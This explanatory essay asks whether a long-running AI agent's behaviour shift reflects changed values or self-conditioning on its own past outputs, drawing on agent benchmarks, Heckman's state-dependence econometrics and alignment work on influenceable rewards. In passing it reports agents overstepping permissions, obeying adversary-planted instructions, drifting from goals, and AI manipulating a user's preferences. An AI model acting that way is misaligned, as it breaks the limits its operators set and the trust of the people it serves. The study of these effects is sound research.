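# Distinguishing Changed Values from Self-Conditioning in AI Agents

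## What could explain a lasting shift in an AI agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Some agents run for weeks or months, and their behaviour can change during that time. One possible reason is that the agent's values have changed, meaning roughly that it now tends to prefer different things across many situations. Another is self-conditioning, in which the agent's earlier outputs stay in the text that the model receives at each step and influence what it produces next. Both can lead to the same observable behaviour.

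### How an agent's outputs return to its input

A language model takes in text and computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Its *weights*, the numbers set by training, determine how it computes them. The input text is the *context*, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when sampling from the model. Software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the output is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software should always take the most probable token.

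An agent wraps this process in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a command. If it produces a tool call, the program executes it, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. The new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the old one. Codex's requests are stateless, so each one must include the history.

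Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, supply a convenient notation. At step $k$ the model receives a context $C_k$ and generates a response $G_k$, and the environment returns a result $R_k$. For an agent that only ever appends to its context, this gives

$$C_{k+1} = C_k \oplus G_k \oplus R_k, \qquad G_k \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid C_k),$$

where $\oplus$ joins two texts end to end and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The second expression matters most for what follows. If $\theta$ stays fixed, and the software that runs the model does too, then any difference between the agent's behaviour at step 1 and at step 1,000 must come from the context or from the luck of the draw.

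Late in a task, the history makes up a large part of the model's input. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) reports an average ratio of input to output tokens of about 100 to 1 for Manus, a general-purpose agent whose typical task takes around 50 tool calls. Histories eventually outgrow the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter substitute, which is called compaction, while other agents write notes to files and read them back later. In both cases, the agent's later inputs still contain traces of its past outputs.

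### Six explanations for one shift

Consider an invented example. A company has an agent buy parts, and for each order the agent chooses between a cheap supplier and a more expensive, certified one. On day 1 it picks the cheap supplier in 10% of orders. On day 60 it does so in 60%. Its instructions have not changed. (Agents with this kind of authority do exist: Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines whose AI agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use.)

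The agent's values may have changed, so that it now generally puts low cost ahead of certification. The most straightforward way this could happen is through a change in the model's weights, for instance if someone trained it further on logs of past orders. Whether a shift without a change in weights should also count as a change in values depends on how we define values.

Self-conditioning can shift an agent's behaviour without changing its weights. By day 60 the context holds a long list of past orders, and each cheap one serves as an example for later orders. A few cheap orders in the first week make another slightly more likely, and each new one adds to the examples. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) demonstrated an effect of this kind for mistakes by rewriting models' histories to contain more or fewer errors, though the models they tested with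 step-by-step "thinking" switched on did not show it. Ji, a developer, reports a similar effect from practice, but without measurements. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats similar actions because the context is full of them.

Other material in the context, such as prices, supplier ratings, messages from colleagues and tool results, could also explain the shift. Shopping agents can be extremely sensitive to it. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that changes in ratings, prices, product order and persuasive nudges moved agents' choices, sometimes by 90 percentage points or more, compared with roughly 4 to 10 points for humans. When two products had equal ratings, price became the main differentiator and some choices were close to deterministic. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) isolated the effects of such attributes by shuffling the positions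 of eight products and randomly varying their tags, prices, ratings and review counts. These were 2025 models, and the size of the effect will differ for others. Still, if the cheaper supplier's ratings had caught up with the certified one's by day 60, that alone might account for a jump from 10% to 60%, without any change in the agent's preferences.

The length of the context could also be responsible. Anthropic uses the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as the number of tokens grows. By day 60, an instruction about certification from day 1 is far back in the context. The effect of length is easy to confuse with self-conditioning because the two grow together. Google's report on its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) models notes that an agent playing Pokémon tended to repeat actions from its history instead of forming new plans once its context had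 grown well beyond 100,000 tokens. This observation, which the report calls anecdotal, fits either explanation. The same ambiguity affects research on *goal drift*, a growing departure from the goal an agent was given, whatever the cause. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) links such drift to agents' increasing susceptibility to pattern-matching as the context grows, which involves both the amount of text and its content.

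A difference between copies of an agent that was there from the start can look like a change over time. Suppose the company runs several copies, and the instructions of one put more stress on the budget. If the others finish their work by day 40, the day-60 average covers only that copy, so the average rises even though no copy has changed.

Finally, the shift could come from sampling noise, because each order enters the context for the next. A chance cluster of orders to the cheap supplier early on could set the pattern for weeks. Noise would be a very unlikely explanation if the orders were independent. If the agent places 20 orders a day, 10% is two orders and 60% is twelve. With an independent 10% chance of each order going to the cheap supplier, the probability of twelve or more on a given day would be below one in ten million.

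### What each explanation predicts

Three interventions help separate these causes. The company can restart the agent with its original instructions and an empty history. It can keep the history but edit it so that the agent appears to have mostly chosen the certified supplier. Or it can leave the day-60 history unchanged and give the agent an unrelated task with a similar trade-off, such as choosing between a cheap translator and a vetted one.

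| Explanation | Restart with empty history | Past choices rewritten | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed values, held in the weights | Stays near 60% | Stays near 60% | Leans towards the cheap option here too |
| Self-conditioning | Returns to about 10%, may climb again | Falls | Little effect, unless the task resembles ordering |
| Other material in the context | Returns to about 10%, unless the new prices or messages are still present | Stays near 60% | Little effect, unless the material is general (e.g. a memo on saving money) |
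| Length of the context | Returns to about 10% | Stays near 60% if the length is the same | Poorer recall, with no particular lean towards cheapness |
| Difference from the start | Each copy returns to its own original rate | No change | The same copy may stand out again |
| Sampling noise | Scatters around the long-run average | Scatters likewise | No consistent effect |

The restart is the easiest of the three to carry out. With fixed weights and no stored notes, it recreates the conditions of day 1, so the rate has to return to about 10% whatever happened in between. A return therefore shows that the cause lay in the context. It does not show which part of the context was responsible, or rule out a change in values if an agent's values can shift through what accumulates there.

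Rewriting the past choices separates the explanations better, since the prices, the messages and the length of the record can all stay the same. The unrelated task tests values most directly, but its result is a matter of degree. A changed preference might apply only to buying parts, and a model imitating a record of sixty days of thrifty purchasing could also be thrifty when it picks a translator. Several causes may also operate at once. If a price cut led to the first cheap orders and self-conditioning then multiplied them, the full shift would have required both the price cut and the record of orders.

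### Why the cause matters

The remedy depends on the cause. If self-conditioning or the length of the history caused the shift, clearing the history should help. Sinha and colleagues found that removing prior history mitigated self-conditioning, while prompting models to check their own answers did not fully solve it. If the agent is responding sensibly to new prices, the company should change the instructions, for example by stating how large a saving justifies an uncertified part. If the weights have changed, neither step will fix the cause, and the company needs to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

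A wrong diagnosis can lead to a harmful fix. Retraining a model whose weights were never the problem takes money and may alter behaviour that was fine. Clearing the history destroys useful information. Ji advises developers to leave failed actions in the context because they make the model less likely to repeat the same mistake. Compacting the history may not remove the part that causes the shift. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compaction preserves architectural decisions and discards redundant tool outputs. A purchasing agent that compacted its history in a similar way would keep the record of its own choices and lose much of the evidence about prices.

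### How much do runs differ anyway?

To tell whether there is a shift to explain, the company needs a baseline for how much the agent's behaviour varies when nothing relevant has changed. Nicholson (2026) makes this argument for single prompts in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*. In her tests at temperature 0, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for one small model and 9% for another. At temperature 0.7, it was about 99% for both. She measured only wording, so many of those differences may be harmless paraphrase.

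The best evidence for agents comes from Bjarnason and colleagues, who collected 60,000 runs on a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, using three models and two versions of the surrounding program. They repeated each set-up ten times, and the share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between a set-up's best and worst repeats. Temperature 0 did not remove the spread, because details such as floating-point rounding and the batching of requests still vary.

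They also traced how the differences arise. Two runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. In one case, two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens, then one planned to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. The first looked in a single file and failed, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task. As in the loop described above, a small random difference entered the context and shaped every later step. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, likewise found the most variance on complex tasks, where an early divergence can compound over more decisions.

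Comparing the purchasing agent's 50-point shift with a spread of 6 points is not enough to rule out chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median level of variation, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference, and one run may be enough for a 10-point difference. But their spread is for an average over 500 separate tasks, and individual results can vary much more than the average. In five repeats of *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test built on particle-physics software, the average scores of ten deployed models barely moved, with a typical standard deviation of 0.0126 on scores between about 0.6 and 0.8. Yet 49 of the 280 individual pass-or-fail outcomes changed at least once. In *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), one bargaining agent's overall success rate stayed within a point across three repeats, while the rate at which it obeyed instructions planted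 by an adversary was 57%, 46% and 47%.

The purchasing agent makes the same kind of choice repeatedly in a single long run, so it should be compared with other long runs. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents managed a simulated vending-machine business, including orders from suppliers, with five runs per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer, started with $500 and finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93, but its worst run ended at $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In the shortest run, the model assumed its orders had arrived before they had, and it never recovered. Those models are old, and newer ones may be steadier. The current edition, *Vending-Bench 2*, still averages its headline score over five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark.

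*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents that overstep their permissions. It repeats its tests four times and reports a standard deviation below 0.02 in every model's drift rate. For the three models that drifted most, a task that produced drift once did so in roughly 83–86% of repeats. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the drift, but the repeats don't identify its cause.

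The equivalent test for the purchasing agent would be to start perhaps twenty copies from day 1, with the same weights, instructions and sequence of prices and messages, and run each for sixty days. If nearly all of them end close to 60%, the shift is systematic, and the three interventions can help narrow down its cause. If they end anywhere between 5% and 90%, the deployed agent's 60% is a chance result from a wide spread, and a change in values isn't needed to explain it. If one run ends near 60% and the other nineteen stay near 10%, the company should look for whatever set that run apart, starting with its configuration on day 1.

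## What would count as a change in the agent's values?

On day 60, one manager at the company suspects that the purchasing agent's values have changed, and a colleague suspects self-conditioning. They could both be right, because self-conditioning concerns what caused the shift and changed values concern what it altered. Each claim could be true or false regardless of the other, which gives four cases.

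| What caused the shift? | It altered the agent's preferences | It altered only a narrower response to the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier outputs | After weeks of cheap orders, the agent also picks the cheapest translator and the cheapest courier | The agent continues the run of cheap parts orders, but chooses translators as it did on day 1 |
| Something else | The company trains the model on essays in praise of thrift, and it now favours low cost everywhere | The cheap supplier cuts its prices, and the agent buys there for as long as the cut lasts |

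Economists have met the same overlap. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, asked why people who have had a job, or a spell of unemployment, are more likely to have another. He uses the term "true state dependence" when an experience changes the preferences, prices or constraints that affect later choices, so that an otherwise identical person without the experience would behave differently. A woman who has worked may work again because experience has raised her wage, or because working has reinforced her taste for it, as in some psychological models that Heckman mentions. In either case, past employment would be a cause of later employment. Likewise, proof that the purchasing agent's cheap orders cause further cheap orders would leave open whether its preferences have changed.

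### Stable tastes and a growing stock of experience

Some economists would list nothing in the "preferences" column of the table. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explaining any change in behaviour by prices and incomes.

Stigler and Becker's main device is to separate what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household combines goods with time and skill to produce "commodities", and only the commodities enter its utility function. For example, someone who hears a lot of good music may come to want more of it, which Alfred Marshall attributed to a change in taste. Stigler and Becker write the person's utility as $U(M, Z)$, where $M$ is music appreciation and $Z$ is everything else. Producing appreciation takes listening time and a stock of musical knowledge, which past listening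 builds up. As the stock grows, the same appreciation takes less listening time, so the person consumes more of it, but the utility function $U$ doesn't change. Heroin works in reverse. Past use runs down the stock that helps produce euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more of the drug. If demand for euphoria is inelastic enough, heroin use rises while euphoria falls.

They also treat a case close to the purchasing agent's job, the habit of buying from one supplier. Suppose a search for the best supplier costs $C$, the price just after a search is $p$, and the price creeps up by a fraction $\delta$ with each purchase until the next search. The number of purchases between searches that minimises total cost is then roughly

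$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}.$$

With a search cost of $50, a price of $100 and a 1% creep, the buyer should search at every tenth purchase. For the other nine, it repeats its last choice without searching, and someone reading the order log could easily mistake this for loyalty.

On this view, the agent wants working parts at low cost and has only ever wanted certificates as insurance. After weeks in which uncertified parts arrived on time and worked, the agent has evidence that certificates are worth less than they seemed, so it pays for them less often.

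### Is the redescription empty?

A general version of this move is always available. Let $h_t$ be the agent's history up to step $t$, and let $u_t(x)$ be the utility it attaches to option $x$ at that step. Suppose $u_{60}$ differs from $u_1$. Now define

$$U(x, h_t) = u_t(x).$$

The function $U$ stays fixed while the history $h_t$ changes. At every step, $U(\cdot, h_t)$ ranks the options exactly as $u_t$ does, so the agent's choices can't be evidence for one description over the other.

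In a single run, the trick works whatever caused the change. The history gets longer at each step, so no history occurs twice, and $U$ can take any value at each new one. Even if an engineer had secretly replaced the model's weights on day 30, $U(x, h)$ would still fit the agent's choices. The trick fails only when the agent chooses systematically differently in two runs with the same history, and even then one can add the weights as an argument and write $U(x, h, \theta)$.

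A language model with fixed weights is almost literally a fixed function of the history. Such an agent cannot change its values if "values" means $U$, and it changes them whenever a new price list arrives if "values" means $u_t$, so neither definition helps the company.

Stigler and Becker were aware of the danger. They call their hypothesis trivial in one sense, because it merely tells economists to apply standard economics as widely as possible, and they concede that it can't be proved directly. They defend it on the grounds that it yields sharper predictions. If past use means that people need more of a good to get the same benefit, their model implies that a tax will reduce addicts' consumption relatively little. If past use means that they need less, the tax should have a large effect. Saying only that tastes changed predicts neither result. But an economist who can invent an unobserved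 stock of experience whenever a prediction fails has as much freedom as one who can invent a new taste, so the redescription is informative only to the extent that it limits which parts of the history matter, and how.

Models of habit impose such limits. In Robert Pollak's model of 1970, the amount of a good that a consumer treats as a necessary minimum rises with how much they consumed in the previous period. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's model of addiction, from 1988, puts a stock of past consumption into a fixed utility function. Monosov (2026), in *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems*, borrows the idea to model how the questions people have already asked shape what they ask next, using a running average in which old experience fades. For the purchasing agent, let $x_t$ be 1 if order $t$ goes to the cheap supplier and 0 otherwise, and let $p_t$ be the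 probability of a cheap order. A simple habit model is

$$s_t = \gamma s_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)x_t, \qquad \ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = a + b\,s_t.$$

$s_t$ is roughly the share of recent orders that were cheap, $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) sets how slowly older orders lose influence, $a$ is the agent's tendency to order cheap when it has no past cheap orders, and $b$ is how strongly past cheap orders increase that tendency. A 10% rate on day 1, when $s_t$ is zero, gives $a \approx -2.2$. If half the recent orders are cheap when the rate reaches 60%, then $b \approx 5.2$.

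With $a$ and $b$ held fixed, the model makes testable predictions. If someone rewrites the record so that a quarter of recent orders are cheap, the rate should drop to about 29%. If nobody intervenes, the rate should keep climbing past 60% until it matches the recent share, at around 94%. An agent whose baseline $a$ has risen to 0.4, and whose record has no effect on its choices, would stay at 60% in both situations. Both agents fit some $U(x, h)$, so the useful question is which terms of the function changed.

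Pollak's and Becker and Murphy's models also differ in whether the consumer looks ahead. Pollak's consumer ignores how today's consumption affects tomorrow's wants, whereas Becker and Murphy's takes this into account and may avoid a first dose because of its later effects. Like Becker and Murphy's consumer, an agent that maximised a fixed $U(x, h)$ over the whole sixty days would consider how a cheap order on day 1 affects its later choices. It might order differently if it knew that the company would wipe the record each night. An agent that merely continues patterns in its context would not have this reason to order differently.

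### Choices that depend on the path

The AI alignment literature also discusses agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their current state. In an early essay, John Wentworth imagined someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. Splitting "New York" into two states, one for each route, makes the preferences stable again. This is the same approach as $U(x, h)$, except that a hidden internal state replaces the full history.

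Wentworth also proposed treating such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with a fixed utility function and a veto over any change. He had financial markets in mind, where each trader has a stable goal but the market as a whole does not maximise any single utility function, because its behaviour depends on how past trades have distributed the wealth. A purchasing agent might have one subagent for cost and one for reliability. If one supplier is cheaper and another is more reliable, one of the subagents will veto any switch between them, so the agent stays with the supplier it started with. Two copies with identical subagents could therefore buy from different suppliers indefinitely.

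Wentworth has since withdrawn part of the argument. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell consider two people choosing pizza together. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. If those are the only swaps on offer, they are stuck with mushroom. If each agrees in advance to waive his veto with a suitably chosen probability, they get anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps in its preferences has a reason to commit itself to preferences without gaps. They admit that their set-up is odd because the members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the agreement.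 *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reply from a 2023 research programme, rejects their conclusion and offers theorems to show that agents with such gaps need not choose strategies that are worse by the agents' own preferences.

Whoever is right, the pizza contract complicates the idea of changed values. After signing, the pair accepts swaps it used to refuse, so its preferences look new from outside, although neither John nor David wants anything different. But a committee with vetoes explains the purchasing agent's shift poorly, because vetoes would explain why an agent stuck with a supplier, and this one drifted. If the reliability subagent blocked the cheap supplier on day 1 and the offers stayed the same, it would also block it on day 60, unless the subagents had struck a bargain in between. The committee is also only a way to represent behaviour, so even a good fit would not show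 that the model contains subagents.

### Which preferences set the standard?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies people whose preferences an AI system can influence. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice, in which an agent's actions move it between states and it tries to maximize its total reward under a fixed reward function. In the extended model, the reward function can change from step to step, partly because of what the AI does.

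In one of their examples, Bob's AI system can show him conspiracy theories. He initially rates this at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates further exposure at 100. If each of three steps is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, showing him conspiracy theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone totals 30. If all three steps are scored by his initial preferences, showing him conspiracy theories totals −300.

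Carroll and colleagues prove that any such problem becomes an ordinary one with a fixed reward function once someone has decided how to score whole histories. The proof puts the full history into the state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is the score. This is the fixed-utility redescription again, and it assumes an answer to the disputed question of whose preferences the score should use. Carroll and colleagues also argue that the mathematics may be unable to settle that question. In a second example, Diana is slumped on the couch and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges. The states, actions and numbers are identical to those in Bob's example, yet many people would side with the later, energised Diana and with the earlier Bob, who had not yet seen any conspiracy theories.

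Even with a complete model of how the purchasing agent's preferences evolved, the company could not determine whether the agent had learned something or gone wrong. Many of the recent orders are mistakes by the agent's day-1 preferences, but by its day-60 preferences, the company wasted money on certificates for weeks. Someone has to choose which standard to apply. A difference from day 1 is a reason to investigate the shift, but it doesn't establish whether the shift was an improvement.

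### Basic and derived preferences

Philosophers distinguish basic preferences from derived ones, which follow from a more basic preference and a belief. Carroll and colleagues, who cite Franz Dietrich and Christian List on this distinction, think that a change in beliefs alone should generally not count as a change in the reward function. They think the same about satiation, because someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another one still has the same tastes.

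The two kinds of change can lead to the same orders, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the cheap part saves $20, and the agent treats a failed part as a loss of $1,000. On day 1 it believes that uncertified parts fail 3 percentage points more often than certified ones, so the expected extra loss is $30 and it buys certified. By day 60 it has lowered its estimate of the difference to 1 point, so the expected extra loss is $10 and it buys the cheap part. Its preference between the suppliers has reversed, but it minds a failure as much as before. Alternatively, it might still believe in the 3-point difference but now treat a failure as a loss of only $500. The expected extra loss is then $15, so it also buys the cheap part. To tell which change had occurred, the company could show the agent a convincing test report of a 3-point difference. An agent whose belief had changed should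 go back to certified parts, while one that now minds failures less should keep buying cheap ones.

The line is hard to draw in practice. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning people's reward functions mix beliefs, moods and biases in with preferences. Monosov warns against assuming that a drift in someone's choices reflects a change in deep preference, since the environment may have changed instead. An AI agent adds a further difficulty, because nearly all of its purchasing preferences may derive from a more basic aim of doing what the company wants. Sixty days of cheap orders without a complaint are some evidence of what the company wants, and an agent that drew this inference from its own record would be self-conditioning without changing its basic preferences.

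### Three workable definitions

The company needs a definition it can apply without first settling what preferences are. Under the strictest definition, the agent's values have changed only if its *weights* have. Under the second, they have changed if the agent chooses differently in the *fresh context* after the restart from how it chose on day 1. Under the third, they have changed if its new leaning *carries over* to unrelated choices, even if that leaning formed within the agent's context and would vanish with it.

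| What happened to the purchasing agent | Altered weights | Fresh context | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on order logs made it favour low cost in every task | Changed | Changed | Changed |
| Training on order logs affected parts orders only | Changed | Changed | Not changed |
| Training made it copy its record more; it restarts at 10%, then parts orders climb | Changed | Not changed | Not changed |
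| Weights fixed; past orders lead to more cheap parts orders only | Not changed | Not changed | Not changed |
| Weights fixed; past orders also lead it to pick cheap translators and couriers | Not changed | Not changed | Changed |

A change in weights is the easiest definition to check, because anyone with access to the model files can compare them. But on its own it is a poor guide to values. Training the model to format invoices also changes its weights, and may not affect its purchasing at all. And under this definition, if the weights are fixed, nothing in the agent's behaviour could be evidence that its values had changed.

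Under the fresh-context definition, harmless training doesn't count as a change in values, while training that matters from the first order does. But if the weights are fixed and the agent stores no notes, nothing can count as a change. The definition also misses the agent in the third row, whose training has made it more suggestible, because that agent behaves perfectly on every first day.

Carry-over comes closest to what people ordinarily mean by values, and it is the only one of the three under which self-conditioning can change them. We would say that a long conversation had changed a person's values if they then made different choices in the rest of their life, without asking whether the effect would survive amnesia. Testing for carry-over takes a good deal of judgement about which choices are unrelated. Buying bolts from another catalogue is related to buying parts, and choosing a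 translator is only somewhat less so, so the company should fix the list of test choices before it sees any results. It should also check for derived preferences. A memo telling the agent to save money would affect how it chooses translators and couriers too, but if the agent was only following instructions, withdrawing the memo should bring the old choices back.

The choice between them can depend on what the company has to decide. Behavior in a fresh context is the right evidence for deciding whether to retrain the model. But a clean result after a restart is not relevant to deciding whether to let the agent start hiring contractors tomorrow, because the agent doing the hiring would still have its sixty days of history.

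## How do economists separate the effects of past choices from lasting differences?

Whichever definition of changed values the company adopts, it still has to find out what caused the shift, and it may have little evidence except order logs. Statisticians faced the same problem in the 1940s when they asked why people who have had one accident are more likely to have another. The first accident might raise the risk of a second, or some people might be accident-prone. Grace Bates and Jerzy Neyman showed in 1951 that counts of accidents per person aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. That requires *panel data*, which follow the same individuals over time, as logs from many copies of a purchasing agent do.

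Heckman uses the term *spurious state dependence* for a correlation between past and present choices that arises only because both reflect some unobserved cause. That cause is often *unobserved heterogeneity*, meaning unrecorded differences between individuals that affect their behaviour. His 1981 chapter is about distinguishing spurious from true state dependence, in which the earlier choice itself affects the later one.

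### Four urns

Heckman begins with an example in which each person repeatedly draws a ball from their own urn of red and black balls and puts it back. A red ball means that the event happens. For the purchasing agent, each copy has its own urn, and a red ball stands for an order to the cheap supplier.

| Urns | What happens to the balls | Counterpart among agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Every urn has the same mix, which never changes | Identical runs that differ only through sampling noise |
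| Unequal | The mix differs between urns but never changes | Lasting differences between runs, such as a stricter budget instruction in one copy |
| Self-filling | The urns start out the same, and each red draw adds red balls | Self-conditioning |
| Drifting | The urns start out the same, and after each draw some balls make way for others at random, whatever the draw was | Values, or another hidden influence, that drift independently of the agent's outputs |

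With identical urns, past draws don't help predict the next one. With the other three kinds, someone who has often drawn red is more likely to draw red again, but the red draws cause this only in the self-filling urns. In the unequal urns, past draws help an observer work out which urn a person has. In the drifting urns, they indicate what the urn contained at the time, which becomes less useful to know as the contents change. The contents of a drifting urn are a *latent state*, a quantity that affects behaviour, may change over time and isn't directly observed.

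If a single copy of the agent goes from 10% cheap orders to 60%, and the change is too large to be chance, the company can rule out identical and unequal urns, because their contents never change. The remaining explanations are self-filling urns, drifting urns, or a mixture of the two. A model that the vendor quietly updates every week would be an example of drift. Economists developed much of the econometrics below mainly for unequal urns, and it handles drift less well.

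Heckman also notes a case in which even complete histories can't separate self-filling urns from unequal ones. This happens when a black draw adds as many black balls as a red draw adds red ones, and the mixes in the unequal urns follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The case is a problem for anyone studying AI agents, because a certified order in the context may be as strong an example as a cheap one.

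### How pooling creates a false effect

Suppose the company runs 200 copies of the agent. Half have instructions that stress the budget, and these choose the cheap supplier with probability 0.8. The other half choose it with probability 0.2. No order affects later ones.

On the first order, 80 of the budget-minded copies and 20 of the others choose the cheap supplier. On the second, 64 of those 80 and 4 of those 20 choose it again. The chance of a cheap order after a cheap order is 68 in 100, or 0.68. By the same arithmetic, it is 0.32 after a certified order. The chance rises to about 0.76 after two cheap orders in a row and about 0.79 after three, but only because a longer run of cheap orders makes it more likely that the copy is budget-minded. In the combined log, this rise looks like a strengthening habit.

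Heckman explains the error with a regression:

$$d(i,t) = \phi(i) + \delta \sum_{t'<t} d(i,t') + U(i,t).$$

Here $d(i,t)$ is 1 if copy $i$ chooses the cheap supplier at order $t$ and 0 otherwise. The copy's baseline is $\phi(i)$, each earlier cheap order adds $\delta$ to the probability of another, and $U(i,t)$ is chance. If an analyst pools all the copies and gives them a single intercept, the average baseline $\bar\phi$, the difference $\phi(i)-\bar\phi$ goes into the error term. Copies with a high baseline have also placed more cheap orders, so the error term is positively correlated with the number of past cheap orders, and the estimate of $\delta$ is too high.

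In the example, regressing the second choice on the first gives a slope of $0.68 - 0.32 = 0.36$, although the true $\delta$ is zero. When past orders have no effect, this slope equals the variance of the baselines divided by the variance of the first choice, here $0.09/0.25$. The bias can also affect other estimates. In a study of employment, it would make having children appear to discourage work less than it does.

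The obvious remedy, giving each copy its own intercept, works well when the logs are long. But Heckman points out that with only two periods, the estimate of $\delta$ is never positive, even if the true value is. Only copies whose first order was cheap contribute to the estimate, because only their records of past cheap orders change between the two periods. Their first choice is coded as 1, so their second can only be the same or lower. In the example, the estimate would be $0.68 - 1 = -0.32$. This method therefore gives a negative effect and the other a positive one from the same 200 logs, although cheap orders have no effect on later orders.

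### Married women's employment

Heckman applied these ideas to a survey of American households, using data on 198 married women aged 45 to 59 and 332 aged 30 to 44. Their employment status was very persistent. Over three years, roughly 80% of the older women either worked every year or didn't work at all.

In his main model, a woman works in year $t$ if

$$Z(i,t)\beta + \delta \sum_{t'<t} d(i,t') + \varepsilon(i,t) > 0,$$

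where $Z$ contains recorded influences such as education, children and the rest of the family's income, and $\varepsilon$ contains everything unrecorded. He let $\varepsilon$ be correlated from one year to the next. If the correlation never fades, the unrecorded influences behave like unequal urns. If it fades with time, they behave like drifting ones.

For the older women, the estimated effect of recent work experience was 1.46 in a model without unobserved heterogeneity and 0.136 in one that allowed for a very general form of it. These numbers measure the shift in the expression above, not in the probability of working. Heckman describes the first estimate as overstated by a factor of ten. In the version he tentatively preferred, the effect was 0.273, so the overstatement was closer to a factor of five. For the younger women, the estimate fell from 1.14 to 0.116 and was no longer distinguishable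 from zero.

The evidence that past work affected the older women's later employment was modest. Heckman could reject a zero effect at the 5% level only by assuming that the variance of the unrecorded influences stayed constant over time. Without that assumption, he could reject it only at the 10% level. The evidence for heterogeneity was much stronger. A model estimated without heterogeneity or recent experience predicted that, over the following three years, about 36 of the 198 older women would never work and 37 would always work. The actual numbers were 96 and 76.

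The unrecorded influences also seemed to drift over time more than to reflect permanent differences between women. Among the older women, the correlation in these influences was about 0.92 between neighbouring years and 0.85 between years two apart. Earlier work had assumed that each woman had a permanent trait plus unrelated yearly shocks, which would make the two correlations equal.

All of these results rest on the assumption that past choices do not affect the unrecorded influences on later choices. Heckman says his chapter cannot test this assumption. Suppose weeks of cheap orders gradually changed the purchasing agent's preferences. The new preferences would be an unrecorded influence produced by past choices, and the method could attribute their effect to heterogeneity. The method therefore performs worst when self-conditioning and changed values occur together.

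In an appendix, Heckman also attributes 49% of the effect of work experience to higher wages and the rest to other sources, which could include psychological reinforcement. To get this split, he had to assume that local unemployment affects women's employment only through wages, and he admits that others could easily challenge this assumption.

### Short logs and unknown baselines

A simpler model is now standard, and Pigini, Pionati and Valentini (2025), in *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models*, give a clear account of it. With one common choice of error distribution, it becomes

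$$\ln\frac{p_{it}}{1-p_{it}} = \alpha_i + \beta d_{i,t-1} + \kappa x_{it}.$$

Here $p_{it}$ is the probability that copy $i$ chooses the cheap supplier at order $t$, $\alpha_i$ is the copy's lasting baseline, and $x_{it}$ is a recorded outside influence, such as the price gap between the suppliers. The coefficient $\beta$ measures true state dependence. The model is close to the habit model in the previous section, except that only the last order counts and each copy has its own baseline.

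A log that begins partway through a run creates the initial conditions problem. If the log of the 200 copies starts on day 30, 80% of the copies whose first logged order is cheap are budget-minded. An analyst who treats that order as unrelated to $\alpha_i$ will tend to credit it with an effect that comes from the baseline. Heckman gave the first logged choice its own equation and let its error correlate with the errors in later choices. In 2005, Jeffrey Wooldridge proposed a simpler approach, which models the baseline as depending on the first logged choice. For AI agents, saving the complete log is better because it avoids the problem. If a copy started with an empty history, there are no earlier choices to reconstruct.

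The analyst also has to decide what to assume about the baselines. A *random-effects* estimator assumes that they follow a particular distribution, usually a normal one. Its basic form also assumes that they are unrelated to $x$. Gary Chamberlain relaxed this second assumption by letting each baseline depend on the values of $x$ in every period. A *fixed-effects* estimator lets the baselines take any values. It can estimate a baseline for each copy, but in short logs the errors in those estimates bias the estimate of $\beta$.

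This contamination shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of orders per copy, so economists can correct for it. If the estimate from the full logs is about $\beta + B/T$ for some constant $B$, then the estimate from each half should be about $\beta + 2B/T$. Doubling the full estimate and subtracting the average of the two half-log estimates leaves $\beta$, apart from smaller errors.

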